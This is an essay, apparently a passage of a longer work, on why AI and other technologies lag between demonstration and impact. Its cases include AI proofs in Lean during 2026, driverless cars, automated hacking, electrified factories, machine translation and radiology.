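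In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked the Lean community to check a theorem of his that he was not fully sure of, and volunteers finished in July 2022. In late 2023 Terence Tao and three co-authors proved a conjecture about sets of numbers, and Tao organised a group that formalised the proof in about three weeks. Flyspeck had taken eleven years, though for a much longer proof. But Mathlib still lacked most of modern number theory. *Accelerating mathematics*, a post on the Xena Project blog, notes that anyone adding the Langlands programme, a large network of conjectures central to number theory, had to be an expert in both that field and Lean. People with those skills kept leaving for technology companies.

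Language models supplied the missing guesses. A model trained on a great deal of mathematics proposes a next step, Lean accepts or rejects it and returns whatever remains to be proved, and the model tries again. In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI built a system of this kind that found shorter proofs of theorems in an existing formal library, and the library's maintainers adopted some of them.

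In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. This was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, a gold-medal result, within the contest's time limit and with proofs in ordinary prose. In a January 2026 Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt treated an Olympiad gold as the baseline for every frontier model.

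Progress on open problems was slower at first. A team at Brown University and elsewhere tried AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs by repeated mutation, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known answer on 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, a team member, thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. In the spring of 2026, a researcher could still reasonably have called these systems assistants. In May, The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) described an agent that combined a language model with Lean and solved nine open problems left by Paul Erdős.

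### The results of 2026

In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten well-known open problems. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find them would have cost roughly $2,000. The same month, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that certain points of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. The attempt did raise the share of those points known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

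In September, a proof appeared that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counted it as the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize problems. That month, Anthropic also published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of preprints at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, or about 9%. The company classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired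 fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Researchers could understand the result almost at once.

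Also on 26 October, the company Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the classification of finite simple groups. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days. The agents found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. The project took far less effort than the earlier ones.

| Theorem | Finished | Original proof | Who formalised it, and how long it took |
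|---|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification | 2012 | 255 pages | Gonthier's team, about six years |
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | about 300 pages and much code | Hales and more than twenty others, eleven years |
| Scholze's theorem | 2022 | one long technical argument | volunteers, about a year and a half |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026 | about 130 pages resting on a large literature | dozens of AI agents under one researcher, 11 days |
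| Classification of finite simple groups | October 2026 | about 15,000 pages | dozens of AI agents under Axiom Math's staff, 24 days |

Wiedijk's long-running page *Formalizing 100 Theorems* tracks which theorems on a popular list of a hundred have been formalized. All of them now have been, and Fermat's Last Theorem was the last.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. Alpöge had guided the model for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The proof existed only as 17 million lines of Lean, several times the size of Mathlib. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

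### How mathematicians accepted a proof nobody had read

The checking took one day. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask of any Lean proof written by AI: Does the formal statement mean what people think it means? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four. Alpöge had used Mathlib's existing statement, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved that statement and nothing weaker.

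Lean's own checker has had at least one serious bug, so the community exported the proof to a 61.6-gigabyte file and ran several separately written checkers on it. One finished in 27 minutes 42 seconds and another in 3 minutes 15 seconds, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). By comparison, the referees of Hales's 300-page proof needed years to become 99% certain it was correct.

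A human proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the same day and fared worse. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, an expert in the field, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

Buzzard's question about the statement is harder to answer for less famous theorems. Only 42% of OpenAI's 372 October results came with complete Lean proofs, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that their formal statements matched the original problems. A Lean proof can also be right while the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show in an October paper, summarised by Torres, that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not follow the written one. The theorem stands because Lean checked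 a proof of it, but that check does not assure readers that the written argument is correct.

### Use and resistance

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year. The ranking is based on how often papers mention a problem, which favours famous questions over useful ones, but no plausible change to it would reduce the count to that of a normal year.

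That count measures what a few companies' best models can do, not how many mathematicians use AI. Disclosures in new papers give a rough estimate of use. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (2026) reports that the share rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

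Some of the rise reflects new habits of disclosure. De Bie's September count covered 152 papers and found AI in the mathematics of about a third of them. He asked every paper's authors for a statement on AI use, and several promised to add one. The publisher Springer told him that statements would be compulsory by the end of the year. Of the 67 papers that did carry a statement, only six reported no use of AI. Authors who avoid AI may see no need to mention it, so that ratio may exaggerate use, but a jump from 4% to about half in seven months is too large for disclosure habits alone to explain.

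Mathematicians objected in public as quickly as they adopted the tools. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, calls for action on the problems AI creates in research and says only people should receive credit. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) describes the declaration's rules as an attempt to keep AI from overpowering humans in the subject. In September, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

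The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no person could understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The next day's checks addressed the complaint about certainty about as well as anyone could, but not the one about understanding. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three results of that day by how far people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last.

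Readers of the four colour proof made the same complaint in 1976. It gave mathematicians a reason to leave provers alone then, but it no longer does, because machines now solve problems that mathematicians badly want solved and people can use a chatbot without learning a formal language. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes that mathematicians get credit for "motivated explanations", accounts of why an argument works, as they have for proofs. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) found the responses on mathematicians' blogs mostly positive, even though the bloggers expected their daily work to change.

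### One long lag or a short new one?

The programs that solved the problems of 2026 came 70 years after the Logic Theorist, but only six years after Polu and Sutskever's system and two after the Olympiad silver. The shorter intervals better describe progress in finding proofs, because the 2026 programs learned from human mathematics, an approach the Logic Theorist's designers had neither the data nor the computers to attempt. Symbolic search of the kind EQP used did not become powerful enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis. It survived as an aid to mathematicians. The proof assistant Isabelle, for instance, uses automatic provers to fill small gaps in proofs.

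Finding proofs did not always depend on Mathlib, the formal library. The 2025 gold-medal solutions were written in plain prose, and 58% of the October results came without a complete Lean proof. Models would probably have solved many of these problems without Mathlib.

Acceptance of the Riemann proof depended on a checker, because nobody could have refereed its 250,000 pages. Lean descends from a line of proof assistants that began with Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath in 1967, and Alpöge's library is built directly on Mathlib. For results of that size, models depended on decades of unfashionable work on formalisation, so it is fair to describe the delay as a long lag. An observer in 1996 could have foreseen the checking tools but had little basis for predicting when models capable of producing such proofs would arrive.

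### Outside mathematics

The software equivalent of Flyspeck was the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 an Australian team proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C do what its specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years, an effort few software companies would make. Since then, companies have used verified code mainly where the requirement is short and mistakes have serious consequences. Mozilla put verified encryption routines into Firefox in 2017, and Amazon uses Lean to prove properties of Cedar, its language for deciding who may access what.

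Models that can write 17 million lines of Lean should greatly reduce the work needed for a proof like seL4's. The method was already in use in 2026, when two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. But proof checkers are unusually easy to verify, because logicians have known for a century exactly what they should do.

The October results have had no such effect yet. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications, though he expected some once people understood the ideas. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns how running time grows as problems become very large, so it doesn't guarantee fast solutions to the logic problems that chip verifiers solve every day.

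For most software, nobody has written down what the program should do. A proof would have caught the AI-written patch that gave pictures the wrong colours only if somebody had first specified the right colours in a formal language. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a line or two of Lean, and experts had vetted that statement before the proof arrived. A full statement of what an image library should do would be far longer, and somebody would have to vet it too.

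## Was the delay mainly missing ability or slow adoption?

A delay between a demonstration and its effects could reflect missing ability or slow adoption. If ability was missing, the demonstration showed less than it seemed to, and engineers spent the interval building the rest. If adoption was slow, the machine could already do the job, but firms, regulators and habits held it back. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in all three cases. For example, software companies will not prove much of their code correct until somebody writes down what the code should do, and that wait could be due to a gap in what provers can do or to slowness in the companies.

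The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If ability was missing, better technology shortens the delay, and a large enough advance could end it suddenly. If adoption was slow, a better machine changes little until people retrain, rewrite rules and rebuild workplaces.

### What if everyone had agreed at once?

To separate missing ability from slow adoption, it helps to ask whether the system would have been usable if regulators, buyers and funders had all agreed to its use on the day of the demonstration. Funders here are people paying to buy and install the system as it stood. Money for further research doesn't count, because research is how engineers supply missing ability.

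Nobody could have run a taxi service with Boss, the car that won DARPA's Urban Challenge on 3 November 2007, even if every state had licensed driverless taxis and every city had welcomed them the next day. Boss's recovery software had activated about once every three miles on a course with no pedestrians or traffic lights.

By 2017 the question was harder to answer. Waymo was running vans in the Phoenix area with nobody at the wheel, Arizona's rules were light, and Google's parent company was funding the work. Waymo still took three more years to open the service to the general public, while it improved the software and gathered evidence of its safety. Gathering evidence fits neither explanation well, because even if everyone had accepted the cars, the public would have had to find out by riding whether they were safe enough.

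Slow adoption explains more of the delay after October 2020, when California permits and the cost of a fleet affected how fast Waymo's service spread. But Waymo withdrew from freeways for more than two months in 2026, which suggests that some ability was still missing.

A willing buyer in August 2016 would have got little from Mayhem, because it analysed programs for DARPA's stripped-down operating system. Trail of Bits showed that engineers could convert ordinary Linux programs for such a system with hours of work on each, so automated bug-finding was much closer to ready than automated driving was. Automated repair was more clearly unready, because a program's next release would have wiped out any patch to the compiled code. The 2025 systems were closer to ready. Team Atlanta's found ten unknown bugs after researchers moved it off the contest's cloud, but some infrastructure operators who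 wanted such tools could not get permission to use them.

Missing ability explains nearly all of the delay in automated proof finding before the 2020s. Nobody needs a permit to run a theorem prover, but a mathematician who tried EQP the day after it settled the Robbins problem would have found few other open questions that it could answer.

Proof checking, by contrast, was a case of slow adoption. Wiedijk estimated that formalising undergraduate mathematics would take 140 person-years, so two hundred willing mathematicians, a small part of the profession, could in principle have done it in a year. They had little reason to, because a formal proof would earn them neither a new theorem nor a promotion. Their choice was sensible, and the counterfactual test can't distinguish people who resist a useful tool from people who correctly judge that it isn't worth the trouble. Chip makers, who had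 a strong reason to use provers, adopted them within a few years.

### When the demonstration was a dead end

Under both explanations, the demonstrated system was an early version of the one people later used, but the later system may instead have relied on a different method. The theorem prover EQP is the clearest example, since the provers of 2026 learned from human mathematics and take little from EQP's kind of search. The self-driving cars of 2007 are a partial example, since later cars kept their lasers and maps but recognised objects with neural networks instead.

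EQP was a dead end, and Polu and Sutskever's language-model prover, which came 24 years later, was not developed from it. The gap between them is therefore a poor guide to how long engineers need to finish a promising prototype.

The table rates the evidence for each cause. "Strong" means records from the time show that the cause prevented use, "moderate" means the evidence fits but has other explanations, and "weak" means the evidence is thin or points the other way.

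| Cause | Driverless cars | Automated hacking and repair | Theorem proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability missing at the demonstration | Strong: frequent errors on an easy course | Strong for repair, moderate for finding flaws | Strong for finding proofs, weak for checking them |
| No cheap way to show that it worked | Strong: serious crashes are too rare to count in tests | Moderate: tests let through many wrong patches | Weak: a simple program can check a proof |
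| Missing complements | Moderate: each city needed a map | Strong: each program needed hours of preparation | Strong for checking: Mathlib began only in 2017 |
| Rules and permits | Weak before 2020, moderate in California since | Weak in 2016, moderate for infrastructure in 2025 | Weak: mathematicians needed none |
| Habits and rewards | Weak: people paid for rides as soon as they could | Moderate: maintainers had little time to review patches | Strong for checking: careers rewarded new theorems |
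| Money | Weak for Waymo, strong for Cruise | Weak: the Pentagon paid for years of prototyping | Weak: the shortage was of willing people |
| Dead-end method | Moderate: learned perception replaced the 2007 methods | Weak: fuzzing stayed in use | Strong for finding proofs, weak for checking them |

These ratings probably lean towards technical causes, because engineers wrote most of the surviving accounts and described the problems they worked on. Potential customers who never telephoned left no record of their reasons.

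### Factories, dynamos and the J-curve

The best-known evidence for slow adoption comes from electricity. Thomas Edison opened a central generating station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). They took roughly two more decades to reach half, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

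In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. Many early buyers of electric motors put one where the steam engine had stood and kept the shafts, which saved them little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on David's account, add that workers gained autonomy and that owners had to hire and train people differently.

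By the counterfactual test, this lag also came partly from missing ability and partly from slow adoption. If every factory owner had agreed to electrify in 1882, they could have bought light from Edison's station but not a practical motor for most of their machines. Such motors were on sale by about 1900, so slow adoption may account for half of the forty years. Even then, David thought the owners had good reason to wait, because their old buildings still worked and replacing them early would have lost money.

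Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how a rebuilding period of this kind distorts economic statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 workers each make one unit a day, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its processes around a new machine. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten are producing something valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count improvements to a firm's organisation as output. When the redesign is complete, all 100 return to production and make 120 units. The statistics then count the whole gain as productivity growth and credit none of it to the earlier investment. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, first falling and then rising faster than it should.

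The three economists estimated this hidden investment from firms' stock-market values. Once they counted the part connected with computer hardware and software, their estimate of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

The J-curve describes a delay between adoption and impact, since a firm in the productivity dip has already adopted the machine. Formal mathematics followed a similar path, at least by the usual measure of new theorems. Flyspeck and Mathlib took years of work on known results, and in November 2026 Mathlib helped the Lean community check the Riemann proof in a day.

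The J-curve is hard to test as an explanation because its dip looks the same as failure while it lasts. Managers whose AI project is losing money can always say they are still investing, and only a later rise can prove them right.

### The "normal technology" argument

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the lesson of electrification to AI. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning one comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect its transformative economic effects to take decades. Their argument has three premises, about safety, learning from use and organisational change.

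Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are slow to hand over decisions that can hurt someone. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, for decisions in areas such as criminal justice and child protection. Most relied on decades-old statistics, mainly regression on a small set of hand-picked inputs. None used transformers, the design behind modern language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the use of older methods largely to safety. Testers can't anticipate every situation in which a complex model will have to work, and regulators add limits of their own.

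This is weaker evidence of slow adoption than it first appears. The main example is Epic's sepsis tool, but a hospital that adopted it faster would only have had a bad tool sooner. A more complex model might also have predicted people's behaviour no better than regression did, in which case agencies would have gained nothing by adopting one.

The premise about learning is that developers can find out some things only from use. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, surpassed every human chess player within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars, however, had to learn on real streets, where safety concerns slowed each round of testing. Such testing uncovers small problems like the one in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, where Waymo cars crowded into a parking lot next to apartment buildings kept honking at one another in the middle of the night.

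Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same in offices, because much of what firms know isn't written down and privacy concerns discourage them from sharing data. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, may need its own loop.

If a machine can gain part of its ability only by working, ability is missing partly because adoption is slow, which undermines the choice between the two explanations. This describes driverless cars well, but not theorem provers, which can practise without customers because Lean can check each attempted proof at once. Provers went from Olympiad silver to the Riemann hypothesis in little more than two years.

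The third premise is that organisations, laws and habits change slowly even where nobody is in danger. The main evidence is electrification, but Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether adoption has sped up since. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people spent using each.

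Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, offers a more direct explanation. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering and maintaining the result. He estimates that coding is perhaps a third of the work. If AI made that third ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, a 30-day job would take 21 days, and instant coding would save only one more day.

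Different factors therefore slow each stage between invention and impact. Narayanan's slides list unreliability as the limit for products, learning curves and safety for early adoption, and organisations, laws and norms for the last stage. Faster invention removes none of these limits, so he and Kapoor argue that their conclusion holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

### Lasting limits or temporary gaps?

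Critics reply that the delay comes mostly from things AI can't do yet. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel dismissed talk of slow diffusion as "cope for missing capabilities". Borrowing an argument from the writer Steven Byrnes, he said that skilled, experienced immigrants fit into an economy without any reorganisation, so an AI with the same abilities would too, and firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on it.

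Patel attributes the delay to models' inability to learn on the job. A biologist he met had been judging whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An engineer could train a model for that task, but every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a working day involves a hundred such small judgements.

Patel's argument is persuasive for office work but less so where trust matters. Even able foreign-trained doctors often have to repeat exams and training before they can practise. Employers can also hold a person responsible for a mistake.

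The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* has AI transforming the world within a few years, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to adopt sepsis tools, but doctors started using ChatGPT on their own, and in one study 76% used it for clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association. Most doctors in the survey used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Both figures may be right, since "clinical decisions" is a much looser category. How often a chatbot changes a treatment would be a better measure, but it is harder to obtain.

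The AI Futures Project also argues that learning from use doesn't have to be slow. A teenager can learn to drive within months with occasional practice, and some drive tolerably after 10 to 20 hours. On this view, driverless cars took two decades because current methods need a lot of data, and researchers may reduce that need.

That is a good argument against the view that learning must take decades, but someone still has to show that the learning worked. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles without a death would be the same whether the software learned in ten years or ten minutes. Governments license teenagers partly because they have long records of how young drivers behave, but they have no such records for a new kind of driver.

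Another objection, from the 2026 blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that the history of electricity in factories may be a poor guide to AI, because earlier inventions complemented human thought whereas AI imitates it. The post concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion, but treats slow adoption as a fact about institutions that reveals little about the technology.

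Its best example of a temporary gap is chess. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted matches in which a person and a computer played as a team. He argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the human partner had stopped adding anything. An observer in 2005 could easily have mistaken that partnership for a permanent division of labour.

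theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it covers everything a person can do. If it does, the other 20 days of Narayanan's 30-day software job could shrink as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think missing ability alone explains the delay, because they see many of the limits as lying outside the AI. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where trials of a treatment can require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. He also points out that AI agents' reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points in two years, while their accuracy rose sharply. The reliability figures come from the study by Rabanser and colleagues, and its scores can barely change even when an agent becomes much more useful.

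Narayanan and Kapoor have narrowed their thesis to economic effects. They treat misuse separately because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They also admit that they may be wrong altogether, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it builds better versions of itself. In July 2026 Narayanan defended the framework only "unless and until" a break of that kind occurs.

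Patel now thinks such a break is close. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He still thinks missing ability explains the present delay. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he repeated that weak learning makes current models less productive at work.

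The two sides disagree most clearly about tasks that AI can already do reliably and is allowed to do. Patel's argument implies that AI use should spread quickly for these tasks, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effect to take years.

Mathematics in 2026 is a partial test. In July, Narayanan hypothesized that, outside a few narrow domains such as Erdős's problems, language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. By the end of November, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the gap he described was temporary, at least in mathematics.

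His claim about the economy has held up better so far, since Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for the October results, though a few weeks is too short to tell. Within mathematics, about half of new papers disclosed AI use within months, so AI spread much faster there than electric motors did in their time. But mathematicians did not need permits, new buildings or trial patients to start using it.

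## Are these three cases typical?

Driverless cars, automated hacking and theorem proving are well known partly because people waited so long for them. When a demonstration becomes a product within eighteen months, people write about the product and forget the demonstration. A forecaster who knows only the famous cases will probably expect new technologies to take longer than they usually do.

### How selection distorts the record

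Suppose engineers demonstrate ten technologies. Nine reach ordinary use in two years and one takes twenty, so the average lag is 3.8 years. Suppose also that writers pick technologies in proportion to their lag, because a long wait produces more forecasts and more disappointment. The average lag among the technologies they pick is then about 11.5 years, about three times the true average.

Prize contests lengthen the recorded lags in a different way. DARPA had reason to offer a prize for a desert crossing in 2004 because nobody could yet do it, whereas a company usually holds a launch when it has something to sell. A lag that starts with a contest therefore includes development work that a company would have finished before showing anything. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, quotes a description of DARPA as carrying neglected military ideas to proof of concept.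 That is consistent with holding contests early in development, but it describes the agency's research in general, not the timing of its contests.

A fairer sample would include everything a funder backed at the same time, whether or not it succeeded. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, the subject of Roland and Shiman's history, comes close because it funded several technologies between 1983 and 1993. Its parallel computers, which split a job among thousands of weak processors, showed that the approach worked. Its speech research led to the first useful speech systems. DART, a logistics planner, helped the Pentagon during the first Gulf War and reportedly saved more than the whole programme cost.

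The same programme's self-driving vehicles, ancestors of the cars in DARPA's later races, were slow and expensive and had trouble with small changes in the road or scenery. Expert systems, programs that reason from thousands of hand-written rules, were useful in a few niches but never became the general tool that DARPA wanted. So one funder's projects from one decade include quick successes, a wait of more than thirty years and some outright disappointments, though the vehicles are the part people now retell.

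Failures distort the record in the opposite direction. A lag can't be calculated without an end date, so every average leaves out technologies that never come into wide use. Supersonic airliners are hard to place in a table of lags because they carried passengers for 27 years and then stopped.

### Translation, proteins and code

Neural machine translation went from a research result to mass use in a little over two years. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, released in September 2014, described a network that read a whole English sentence and then wrote a French one. The network scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. When the researchers used it to choose among an older system's candidate translations, the score rose to 36.5, close to the best result then known.

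Google's engineers spent much of the next two years on speed and rare words. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes splitting words into pieces so that the network could handle words it had never seen, and storing the network's numbers less precisely so that it could translate quickly enough. In side-by-side comparisons by human raters, the new system made about 60% fewer errors than the old one on several language pairs.

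Google Translate launched its new method on 15 November 2016, according to Android Authority's *Google Translate rolls out better text translations in eight languages* (2016). Google's *Found in translation* reports the first eight language pairs covered more than 35% of all queries. Google Translate was already handling over 140 billion words a day, as Schuster, Johnson and Thorat (2016) report in *Zero-Shot Translation with Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*. Its users got the new method without installing or learning anything.

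AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, was even faster. Its second version dominated CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes before laboratories publish them, in late 2020. Less than eight months later, on 22 July 2021, DeepMind and a European laboratory opened a free database of predictions for nearly all of the roughly 20,000 human proteins (EMBL-EBI, 2021, *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures*). The database also covered 20 other species and held more than 350,000 predicted structures at launch, according to *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world's hands* by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive.

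*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than three million researchers had used the AlphaFold database by November 2025. It also cites an independent analysis suggesting that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40% more new experimental structures. These figures show an impact on laboratory work, but the lag continues for patients, since the company describes better medicines as something it expects.

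ChatGPT itself had almost no lag between demonstration and impact, because the demonstration and the product were the same website. OpenAI opened it to the public on 30 November 2022, about two and a half years after publishing its forerunner, GPT-3. GPT-3 had impressed researchers but was awkward for anyone else to use.

Coding assistants spread almost as quickly. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, previewed its Copilot assistant in June 2021 and began selling it a year later. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) examined millions of contributions over five years with a program that recognises AI-written code. It put the recent AI-written share in the United States at around 30%, similar to what Microsoft and Google claimed for their own code, and estimated the country's savings in 2024 at $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion.

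*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) suggests that adoption jumps when performance crosses a threshold of usefulness. On a benchmark of real software problems, the best model of 2024 solved 1.96%, and a model from the same family solved 74.2% by early 2026. But programmers were paying for Copilot in 2022, when no model could reliably complete a whole repair. Copilot suggested only a few lines at a time, so the threshold for a useful assistant was much lower than for a substitute for a programmer.

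### Promises that failed or came back in another form

Machine translation is also one of the best-known disappointments. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating several dozen carefully chosen Russian sentences into English. The program used 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, suggested that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years.

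Twelve years later, ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, found machine translation slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. American funding collapsed. The committee recommended building tools to help human translators instead. The first lasting success came from narrowing the task. From 1977 a Canadian system called METEO translated weather forecasts from English into French, about 80,000 words a day. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and repeat the same few sentence patterns, so METEO rarely had to handle the unexpected words and phrasing found in ordinary writing.

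Google's launch in 2016 came 62 years after the Georgetown demonstration and two years after the neural result. As with theorem proving, the longer lag is the time it took to reach a goal, and the shorter one is the time a company took to use a method that worked.

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon turned to medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson-based tool to recommend cancer treatments. University auditors reported in 2016 that the hospital had not used the tool to treat patients or connected it to its new records system. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022.

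This failure came more from Watson's lack of ability than from the unconnected records system. Quiz questions have one short, agreed answer, usually somewhere in public text, and Watson could skip questions when its confidence was low. Medical notes are incomplete, and specialists can disagree about the best treatment. The victory showed that Watson could find facts quickly, which was only a small part of an oncologist's job.

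Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known forecast about radiology. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, demand for radiologists in the United States is growing, and they earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

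*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts Hinton's forecast with a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. This shortage is hardly evidence about his claim, because technicians operate the scanners and radiologists interpret the images.

AI has still changed radiologists' work. Ten years ago they wrote their reports from the images alone. AI tools can now point out abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue, and some draft a first interpretation, as Wu (2026) describes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*. Wu adds that doctors can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes, which is a reason to keep training them.

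Hinton predicted what AI would be able to do and based career advice on that prediction. The prediction was partly right, since some systems now match doctors on particular diagnoses in research settings. The advice was wrong, but radiologists' high pay doesn't prove that the tools are useless. If AI makes each scan cheaper to read, hospitals may order more scans and need more people to sign the reports.

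### What the adoption-lag data measure

Economists have tried to avoid relying on hand-picked cases by measuring many technologies in the same way. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries, from steamships to the internet. They inferred when each country adopted a technology from the shape of its usage curve. Use tends to rise steeply at first and then flatten, so a curve that is still steep implies a late start. For steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to a 1788 patent, they estimate that the United States adopted the technology in 1813 and Nigeria in 1959.

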